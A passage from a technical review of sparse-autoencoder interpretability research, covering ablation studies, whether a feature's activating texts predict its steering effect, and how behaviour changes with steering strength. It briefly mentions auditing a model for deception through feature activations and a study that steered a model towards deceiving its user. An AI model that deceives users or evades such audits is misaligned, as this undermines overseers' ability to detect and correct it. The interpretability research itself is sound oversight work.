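| 50% | 77% | 1.5 times | 85% |

The first row covers the 15 images per neuron that MILAN uses to write its descriptions. Each of those images has 8.6 times the average impact, as defenders of top examples would expect. But they are only 15 of 50,000 images, so the other images account for more than 99.7% of the impact. Images ranked between the top 10% and the top 50% contribute the most, with 46% of the impact, compared with 31% for the top 10% and 23% for the weaker half.

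The stronger half of the images has more than three times the impact of the weaker half, so Oikarinen and Weng overstate their result when they describe a neuron's impact as spread quite evenly across all inputs. As the last column shows, the measured shares are close to what we would expect if Anthropic were right and impact grew in proportion to activation. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about what counts as a large activation. Large activations account for most of the impact if the term covers the upper half of the range, but very little if it covers only the handful that a labeller reads.

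The close match is probably partly luck, because the averages combine layers that behave differently. The strongest 10% of images accounted for 12% of the impact in the first layer, barely more than an even share, and 39% in the last group of layers.

Neuron 136, from that last group, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label about skiing might fit the strongest images but would leave out the animals.

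#### What the measure counts

Top Impact adds up absolute changes, so small random changes in both directions accumulate instead of cancelling out. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss by 1 on each of the 10 images that activate it most strongly, and changes it by 0.01 or −0.01 at random on each of 990 others. The absolute changes total 10 on the first group and 9.9 on the second, so the top 10 images get about half of the total impact, even though they account for nearly all of the net change in the loss. Some of the impact that Oikarinen and Weng found on weakly activating images could come from such random changes. Signed changes would cause a different problem, because a neuron that helps on some images and hurts on others could have a net impact near zero, and shares of that total would mean little.

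Setting a neuron to zero can also put the network in an unusual state. If a channel's average activation is between 4 and 6 on every photograph, zeroing it removes 4 from the weakest image and 6 from the strongest, so all the images seem to depend on it about equally. If the researchers had instead replaced the activation with its typical value of 5, images with activations near 5 would hardly have changed. Zeroing may be one reason why impact looks so even in the first layer, where channels for simple colours and edges respond to almost any photograph.

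Ranking images by their average activation also mixes strong and weak activations. A small object can activate a channel strongly at one spot while the image's average stays low, and the measure then counts the effect of that strong activation as the effect of a weakly activating image.

SAE features avoid the problem with ablating to zero, since they are already off on most tokens. For the same reason, the percentages for ResNet-50 don't carry over to them. Ablating a feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens does nothing to the other 99.5%, so the 0.5% of tokens where it is strongest account for all of its effect by definition. A comparable measurement would have to rank only the tokens on which the feature fires.

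### Ablating one SAE feature at a time

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured the effects of individual SAE activations in Pythia-410M, a small language model, using a TopK SAE with $k=32$. In 303 cases, involving 57 features, he set one active feature to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

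Activation size was a good guide to the effect. Its rank correlation with the measured change was 0.90, on a scale where 1 means that the two put the cases in exactly the same order. A second predictor reached 0.997. It estimates the change as

$$\frac{1}{2}\,f_i^2\;(\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i)^{\top} G\;\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$ is its direction and $G$ is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small push in any direction on that particular text. The near-perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is a mathematical approximation to the very quantity that Picozzi measured. It does show that the approximation remains good when a whole feature is missing. The gap between the two predictors (0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.14) reflects what activation size leaves out. Two features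 with the same activation can push the model in directions to which its output is very unequally sensitive.

Because the formula also squares the activation, doubling a feature's activation on one text quadruples the predicted change in the probabilities, whereas in the one-layer model it only doubles the change in the logits. Weak firings therefore matter even less by this measure. If activations follow an exponential distribution and sensitivity is the same everywhere, the weaker half of firings provides 15% of the total activation but only 3% of the total squared activation. The 20 strongest of 50,000 firings still provide only about 1.6% of the squared total. In the earlier example of the feature for concept A, the middling firings contribute the most by either measure, with 48% of the activation and about 65% of the squared activation.

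#### Why a correlation doesn't give a total

A rank correlation uses only the order of the cases, so a correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that most of the effect comes from strong activations. Suppose there are ten activations, from 1 to 10. If the effect of activation $a$ is $1+a/100$, each contributes about 10% of the total effect. If the effect is $2^a$, the strongest contributes 50%. The rank correlation between activation and effect is 1 in both cases.

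The correlation also doesn't account for frequency. A set of 303 ablations can show that an activation of 10 usually has a larger effect than an activation of 1, but their total effects also depend on how often each occurs. Picozzi's SAE also kept only the top 32 features on each token, so many of the weakest activations could not be ablated.

The correlation also doesn't isolate the difference between strong and weak activations of the same feature. Each feature appears in about five of the 303 cases on average. Some features may have both larger activations and larger effects than others, which would produce a high correlation even if activation level made little difference within each feature. Testing this would require ablating the same feature many times at different activation levels.

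Two other studies separate the size of an activation from the direction it adds. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained SAE with equally rare features in a random, untrained one. The trained features changed the output about 0.7 times as much as the random ones. But after correcting for the size of the intervention, by measuring the effect per unit of change to the model's internal state, they had about 1.7 times the effect. The corrected figure measures how potent a feature's direction is, so the raw figure is the relevant one for its total effect.

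*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) paired features that respond to a single token with other features that had activations of similar size at the same positions in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the single-token features did more damage to the logits, even among the weakest quarter of activations. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the single-token feature did more damage in every pair, the score was 0.27 to 0.43 in the weakest quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest. So for single-token features at least, weak activations affect the logits more than an arbitrary disturbance of similar size would.

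A large effect can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes models in which a few extreme values put up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of features, and the combination differs between training runs. These features dominate when features are ranked by how much damage ablating them does. On average, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In such a model, the features with the largest effects may reflect how the SAE was trained more than the concepts the model uses.

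### Removing the weak activations together

Ablating one feature at a time could miss the combined effect of many weak ones. In *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a forum post, researchers removed them all at once from an SAE for Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. They tried four rules for deciding which activations were weak:

- the lowest few on each token
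- those below a set percentage of the feature's maximum
- those in the feature's lowest percentiles
- those below one fixed value for all features

The fixed value worked best. With it, removing half of the active features on an average token raised the model's loss by only about 0.08, which means the model typically gives the correct next token about 8% less probability.

The researchers tested whether weak activations were merely noise. If the SAE used them to copy meaningless variation in the model's state, removing them would make the reconstruction worse but leave the model's predictions unchanged. When they were removed, both got worse to a similar degree, so at least some of the weak activations carried information that the model used. But removing the weakest half of the active features made a difference of only 0.08, which supports Anthropic's view that weak activations matter less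 individually. The test doesn't measure their share of the total effect, because the researchers would also have to measure the damage from removing the strongest half. They also tested only one layer of a very small model.

#### Forcing every activation to be 0 or 1

A more drastic approach is to train an SAE that has no weak activations. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs but set every activation that survived the cut-off to 1. They did the same with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. They were concerned that the exact size of an ordinary feature's activation carries hidden information. For example, one transcoder feature fired on Python code documentation across the top 70% of its activation range, but on many other kinds of text below that.

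The binary versions reconstructed the model less accurately and raised its loss more. In the small model SmolLM2-135M, their features were easier to label on average, but some fired extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of all tokens and had no visible meaning, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature's score by how often it fired, the binary versions lost this advantage and often scored slightly worse.

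They suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. If so, the model needs that information, and an SAE has to represent it somewhere. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary transcoders kept their advantage after weighting, with a labelling score of 0.80 against 0.66. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests instead that very frequent features merge several features that training failed to separate, and proposes better training as the remedy. Binarising also erases the difference between a strong activation and a very strong one, so the missing weak activations can't explain all of the extra loss.

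Quirke and colleagues also tested whether features with good labels account for most of the effect on the loss. They sorted the features of a binary transcoder by labelling score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and ablated one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the loss, except for two with very high scores, which had a larger effect. Since every activation in this transcoder is 1, differences in activation strength can't explain the pattern. Across most of the range, a feature's importance was unrelated to how easily a language model could label it.

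### When the strongest cases are enough

The strongest activations can be enough to detect a concept in a long text. In the earlier example, an alarm that responds only to strong firings is right 98% of the time, though it catches just 196 of the 1,896 tokens with concept A on which the feature fires. But if a document about A contains 20 such tokens, and each has the same independent chance of producing a strong firing, the alarm has an 89% chance of going off at least once. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tested several kinds of concept direction, including SAE features and averages of examples, and found that the few highest-scoring tokens gave the most reliable evidence that a concept was present. Strong examples are also useful for making a first guess at a label, and they deserve the most attention when the concern is a rare but extreme state of the model.

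Someone who plans to ablate a feature needs to know its total effect, because ablation removes moderate activations as well as strong ones, and any side effects will mostly occur on ordinary text. The total effect also matters for tracing how a model reaches its answers, because later layers usually receive a feature at a moderate level. An auditor can't show that a model rarely represents deception by checking only the strongest activations, because a feature that never fires strongly may still fire moderately on many texts.

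## Does what a feature responds to predict what steering it does?

For many SAE features, an accurate description of the texts that activate the feature is a poor guide to what the model does when a researcher amplifies the feature. Examples from the whole activation range improve the description, but they don't show how the feature affects the output. Some features may not have a single effect, because removing them changes the scores of different words in different contexts.

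### Two separate gaps

A label based on top examples can fail to predict steering for two reasons. The labeller may have misjudged what the feature responds to because they saw only its strongest activations, or the feature's effect may differ from what it responds to. Sampling the full range fixes the first problem. In the earlier lighthouse example, it would have revealed the ships, buoys and alarms at lower activations. A labeller might then have guessed that the feature produces safety warnings, but only clamping the feature could have confirmed it.

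Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation data alone do not in general determine an intervention's effect. Let $F$ be the function that turns a model's internal state into an output, such as the score of a certain word. Running the model on ordinary texts shows the value of $F$ only at the states those texts produce. Suppose a state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and $y$ is zero on every text. Then $F=x$ and $F=x+5y$ give identical outputs on every text. But if a researcher pushes the state one unit along $y$, the output stays the same for $F=x$ and rises by 5 for $F=x+5y$.

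The proof applies when the push leaves the space that the texts cover. In the experiments, nearly all of the typical steering push lay outside that space, but this was partly because each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven. Eleven prompts can cover at most ten dimensions of a space with thousands, and a large body of text would cover far more.

A researcher who has the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient of $F$, which gives the effect of a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating one SAE feature, using four combinations of model and SAE. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which fits a straight line to the feature's activation and the output across prompts, was right in only 17–35%. That is worse than guessing, probably because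 the probe read only the last token and predicted no change for a feature that fired only on earlier ones.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical analysis of activations had ranked one feature first, but ablating it barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked feature has the larger effect.

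### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates SAE features that mainly detect something in the text from features that mainly promote certain words. It starts with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to produce its logits. This gives the tokens the direction would promote if it skipped the later layers. The top 20 tokens form the list $\ell$.

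The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, $T$, that are also on the list:

$$S_{in}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in\ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The tokens in $T$ come from 20 to 100 sentences per feature. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add a large amount to the feature's activation, ten times the highest activation of any feature on the prompt. They then find the token on the list that the model ranks highest. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

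$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{original}}$$

The output score is close to 1 if steering makes a listed token almost certain, and close to 0 if steering hardly affects the listed tokens.

A feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Its top five logit-lens tokens were all spellings of "primary", and it fired strongly on that word. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at high strength, the model mostly repeated "school". The feature apparently represents the current word, which later layers use to predict the next one. The label "the word 'primary'" therefore describes the feature's inputs correctly, but it would mislead a user who expected steering to produce that word.

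A feature in layer 22 had the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens were forms of "hair", and when steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The two kinds of feature tend to occur at different depths. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted a word that goes with the one they detect. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

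These results don't establish that a feature's inputs and effects are usually unrelated. The input score uses only strong activations, so a feature could score zero and still fire weakly on the words it promotes. The score also requires an exact match between tokens, so a feature that fires on "her long blonde" and promotes "hair" would score zero, even though its inputs and effect are clearly related.

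#### How much does the output score help?

Steering worked better when Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores. They counted how often any of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in a short steered text. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. But some improvement was almost inevitable, because the output score and this count are both higher when steering promotes the same 20 tokens.

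AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for containing the intended concept, for fluency and for following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one very low rating pulls it down sharply.

| Method, on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
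| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering the features raised scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The two- to threefold gain they describe compares their filtered features with the results that AxBench's creators reported, which is a less fair test of the filter. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all concepts.

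### Labels based on effects

A label can also describe what a feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of writing such labels, for SAE features in three language models and neurons in a fourth. VocabProj applies the logit lens to a feature and gives a language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text, then gives the language model the tokens whose logits changed most. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication but ignores the later layers, which TokenChange includes because it intervenes on the running model.

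The researchers gave each label two tests:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five that didn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.
- For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one produced by steering the feature and two by steering random features. The label passed if the judge could use it to pick the right set, which would happen by chance one time in three.

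Labels based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels based on effects generally did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

One feature illustrates why combining descriptions of inputs and outputs can help. It fired mainly on text about business and competition, and it promoted the concept of war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A reader would not arrive at those phrases from a label that described only when the feature is active or only what it adds.

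Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. The labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23%, the two labels described complementary aspects of the feature. The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the labels. The input label was therefore related to the feature's effect in 87% of cases. However, the comparison included only labels that passed both tests, which probably excluded many of the worst mismatches.

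The comparison doesn't separate the two gaps, because the input labels came mainly from strong activations. Labels from the full activation range might have done better on the output test, but we can't tell by how much.

Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" SAE features, which had not fired on any text in a public database, and built prompts from the words each feature seemed to promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, the running state that each layer adds to, and 9% of those in the model's MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, however, the prompt was a start-of-text marker followed by one token, which reveals little about what the feature does in ordinary text.

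### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's detection test, described earlier, and its usefulness for steering by running AxBench on 100 of its features.

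They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs is also the better one for steering with probability

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}\approx 0.65$$

An interpretability score is therefore better than a coin toss for choosing an SAE to steer with, but not by much.

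Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only features that strongly affected the output. To find them, they amplified each feature and kept those that caused a large change in the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. The correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that the two measures rank about 54% of pairs in the same order.

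Noise may explain part of this fall. The researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group with the best steering score, so luck could have influenced the final ranking. They also compared whole SAEs, so the results don't show whether the better-labelled features within one SAE steer better than the rest. The link also varied with sparsity. Before selection, $\tau$ was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 (not statistically significant) among SAEs with about 520.

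Other properties of a feature may be more useful than its label for predicting what steering it does. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studied 300 SAE features in each of four models, using properties that researchers can measure without steering, such as how often a feature fires and which other features fire with it. Screening features by these properties made steering cleaner on new texts, but the property that worked differed between models.

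### Labels that do predict steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found many SAE features in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B that steer much as their labels predict. They took the labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it fired, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts with a high share. Their matching score accounts for both specificity and sensitivity, and counts weak firings as well as strong ones. They kept only the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

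With labels from several of the sites, steering scored about as high on AxBench as the published LoRA result. On the concept rating alone, it scored nearly as high as prompting. The selection procedure originally included Arad and colleagues' output score, but removing it lowered performance only modestly. Labels based entirely on activations therefore predicted the effects of steering fairly well, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen.

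This suggests that some failures that look like a gap between a feature's inputs and its effects are due to poor labels for the inputs. But better labels don't explain all of the improvement, because the selected features still steered better than random features when they kept their old labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features.

The selection also favours features whose steering effect is likely to match what they respond to. A feature that fires throughout posts about baseball represents a topic, and a text's topic usually carries over into what the model writes next. The feature for "primary" fires on a single word, so it would probably not match any tag. If the procedure already removes most such features, few are left for the output score to filter out. The 50 best matches from an SAE with about 131,000 features show that activations can predict steering, but they are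 weak evidence about a typical feature.

### When the effect depends on the context

The output score comes from one neutral prompt, so it can't show whether a feature has the same effect elsewhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured the effects of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B across many contexts, with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). It has four steps:

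1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
2. In each context, run the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction without the feature. Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so it doesn't affect the comparison.
3. Subtract the logits of the first run from those of the second. The result has one number per token in the vocabulary and forms one point in a cloud.
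4. Scale every point to length 1, leaving only its direction $v_i$, and look for a pattern in the cloud.

The simplest pattern is a single direction, meaning that removing the feature raises and lowers the same logits in the same proportions everywhere. FEGA tests for it with the average similarity between pairs of contexts:

$$C_{ray}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

A cloud that scores 0.80 or more counts as having one direction. If it scores lower, the method checks for other patterns, such as two opposite directions or a space with few dimensions. The ablation always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, so any variation in the effect's direction must arise later in the model.

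#### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues expected the answer to depend on whether a feature is value-like or pointer-like. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the concept of Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, whose result depends on the prompt. The terms come from programming, where a variable can hold a value or the location where a value is stored.

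They used five tasks to find features of each kind. Three require operations on information in the prompt:

- In Literal Sequence Copying, a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- In Word Content, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers among distractors and give their label.
- In PrOntoQA, the model completes rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".

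Token Translation is a mixed case, because the prompt sets the language but the model must have learned the word. For these four tasks, the researchers selected features that were active on at least 90% of examples and across nearly all versions of the prompt. In the fifth task, RAVEL, the model names the country a city is in. For this task, they selected features that can transfer a fact between prompts, for example by making the model say that Paris is in Japan.

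The features selected for the first four tasks clearly mattered. In one SAE, ablating nine features together cut accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But hardly any features had an effect in only one direction. The table totals the results for three SAE designs.

| Pattern of effects | Copying, lookup, rules and translation | Countries of cities |
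|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 25 |
| Two opposite directions, or several distinct ones | 0 | 26 |
| Other low-dimensional patterns | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern fitted | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

*Features that several tasks share count once for each task. The last column excludes 8,750 features with too few usable contexts.*

Only 0.2% of the value-like features had effects in one direction. The two groups differed mainly in the third row, which contains 19% of the value-like features but only 1% of the others. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits in each.

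#### How strict is the test?

A feature can fail the one-direction test and still have a fairly predictable effect. Suppose its effect in each context has a fixed part and an equally large part unique to that context, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The average similarity is then 0.5, well below 0.80, even though removing the feature always changes the same words by the same proportion of the total effect. In this simple case, the fixed part must be twice as large as the variable part to reach 0.80. The results therefore show that almost no feature has the same effect in every context, but they don't show that steering is unpredictable.

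The group of value-like features is also very broad. In one SAE it included 12,900 features, about a fifth of the total, and they almost certainly don't all represent countries. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer, near the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found that features tend to have low output scores. Features closer to the output may have more consistent effects, since fewer layers remain to alter them. The experiments also removed features only where they were naturally active, while steering often adds a feature to text where it would otherwise be inactive.

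#### One output curve or many?

The output-side curve described at the start gives only one behaviour for each clamped value $c$. If the effect also depends on the text $x$, the behaviour is a function $B(c,x)$, and a single curve can only show its average over the texts the researcher chose.

Averaging over prompts can hide a large steering effect. Suppose that turning up a copying feature raises the probability of the correct word from 20% to 80% on each of 100 prompts, and that each prompt has a different correct word. If "apple" is the correct word on one prompt, its probability rises by 60 points there and hardly changes on the other 99, so its average rises by only about 0.6 points. A plot of that average would be almost flat. One curve is still enough to show the steep rise for this feature if it plots the probability of whichever word is correct on each prompt.

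In other cases, no choice of which behaviour to measure may help. For example, a feature might make answers more cautious on medical questions and less cautious on legal ones. Average caution could then be the same at every steering strength, and only separate curves for the two kinds of question would show the effects. Even within one context, a label may fit the model's behaviour at one steering strength but not at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found this for features labelled as AI self-disclaimers.

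## What happens to a model's behaviour as steering grows stronger?

Templeton and colleagues clamped two SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet far above their highest recorded activations. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model identify itself as the bridge. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Both experiments show that a feature can influence the output in a way that fits its label, but they show much less about what either feature does at the levels it reaches in ordinary text.

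If a feature's activations average a tenth of its maximum, a clamp at ten times the maximum is 100 times the average. The clamp also applies at every token, while ordinary text activates the feature on only a few. Researchers can't scale the result down to estimate the effect of a typical activation, because effects need not be proportional to activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which ablating an SAE feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling its activation. Ablation and doubling change the activation by the same amount in opposite directions, so a linear relationship would have made the two effects equally large.

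Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a feature beyond its observed range to get interesting results. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum observed activation, and the value they needed varied by feature. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because they changed one feature at a time, while a real text about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, would also activate related features.

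Suppose a real text about the bridge activates ten features, each of which raises the logit for "bridge" by 1. Clamping one of them to ten times its usual level could raise that logit by the same total of 10, but it would leave out the other nine features' effects on everything else. An extreme clamp may therefore reproduce one effect of a real text while putting the model in a state that no text produces. Activating all ten features at ordinary levels would better show how the model normally uses them.

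### Twenty-nine features at nine strengths

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering instead of relying on single demonstrations. The researchers chose 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social biases or political ideologies, and steered with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. To see how much steering damaged the model, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and PubMedQA, a biomedical question-answering test.

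Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers call this a "sweet spot" and were surprised that all 29 features shared it. But if the nine strengths were evenly spaced, they were five apart, and the test couldn't distinguish a feature that began to do damage at 6 from one that began at 9. If the strengths are multiples of the feature's maximum activation in ordinary text, as in Templeton and colleagues' study, even the sweet spot extends to five times that maximum.

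Within the sweet spot, steering some features had the effect their labels suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47 points. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the model's age bias score by 17% and its disability bias score by 7%.

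Other effects were harder to predict. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% as its strength went from −5 to 5, though a reader might have expected awareness of bias to lower the score. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily fire in contexts about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for a feature about immigration itself.

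Anthropic calls these off-target effects and concludes that the contexts in which a feature fires don't always predict what steering with it will do. The gender feature's label names a topic but no direction, so it gave no clear basis for predicting bias scores. In a small comparison, changing the prompt also had off-target effects of similar size, so they may not be unique to feature steering. The estimates are also noisy, with ten sampled answers per question.

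Most of these results compare only the two ends of the sweet spot, so they show how large an effect is but not how it changes in between. Weaker steering could avoid an off-target effect that appeared only at a strength of 4, but not one that grew in step with the intended effect.

### Curves with more points

Four later studies measured behaviour at several steering strengths. Bas and Novak (*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, 2025) steered a model towards 50 behaviours, such as talking like a pirate or deceiving the user. Jeong (*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, 2026) steered models towards emotions. Frising and Balcells (*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, 2025) tried to make a model more or less extraverted. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) steered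 models off the topic of a question and counted how often they corrected themselves and returned to it.

| What the researchers steered with | Model | Strengths | Result as strength increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors for 50 behaviours | Llama 3.1 8B | Coefficients from 1 to 20 | The trait became stronger, then weaker, while coherence fell throughout |
| Steering vectors for emotions | Nine models with up to 3 billion parameters | Five, from 0.005 to 0.05 | The emotion changed, and in six models the text later broke down |
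| Steering vectors for extraversion | Llama 3.3 70B | From −0.4 to 0.4 | Questionnaire answers changed in uneven steps |
| SAE features unrelated to the question | Llama 3.3 70B | Ten | Self-correction became more common, then rarer |

#### Traits that fade while coherence falls

Bas and Novak built each steering vector from five prompts that called for a behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As the steering coefficient increased, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the largest coefficients.

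Trait scores can fall in the second half of the inverted U because more answers become unreadable, even if the push towards the trait hasn't weakened. A judge can hardly recognise a personality in text that makes no sense. Suppose that, at three increasing strengths, readable answers score 40, 70 and 90 for the trait, unreadable ones score zero, and 95%, 80% and 30% of answers are readable. The average trait score is then 38, 56 and 27, so it rises and then falls even though the trait keeps getting stronger in the readable answers.

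Stronger steering worked better for a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits. The exceptions support this explanation, because double spacing is still visible in a paragraph of nonsense, while a trait like narcissism probably isn't.

Where the peak falls also depends on how researchers build the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. A recommended strength therefore applies to a particular vector, not to the behaviour in general. Bas and Novak's comparison between kinds of behaviour is less reliable. They describe personas as peaking higher than personality traits, but in their overall comparison with prompting, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas.

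#### From flip to collapse

Jeong found that behaviour can change abruptly as steering grows stronger. In GPT-2, steering an aggressive text towards calm did little at a strength of 0.01. At 0.02, the probability a separate emotion classifier gave to anger dropped from 0.945 to 0.041, and the probability it gave to joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. Jeong calls this the flip point, and distinguishes it from the sweet spot, where steering works best, and the collapse point, where the text degrades.

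Doubling the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 almost reversed the classifier's output, but the model's internal state may have changed gradually. The models always chose the most probable next token, so when two tokens had nearly equal logits, a tiny change could switch which one was chosen and affect every later word. The curve also has no points between 0.01 and 0.02, so it can't show whether the change was abrupt or just fast.

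The effect of the highest strength varied between models. Jeong used another language model to measure the perplexity of each text, then divided the perplexity at a strength of 0.05 by the perplexity at 0.005.

| Model | Jeong's description | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Surgical | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | Surgical | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
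| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | Repetitive | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | Explosive | 78.8 | 958.8 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | Explosive | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | 125 |

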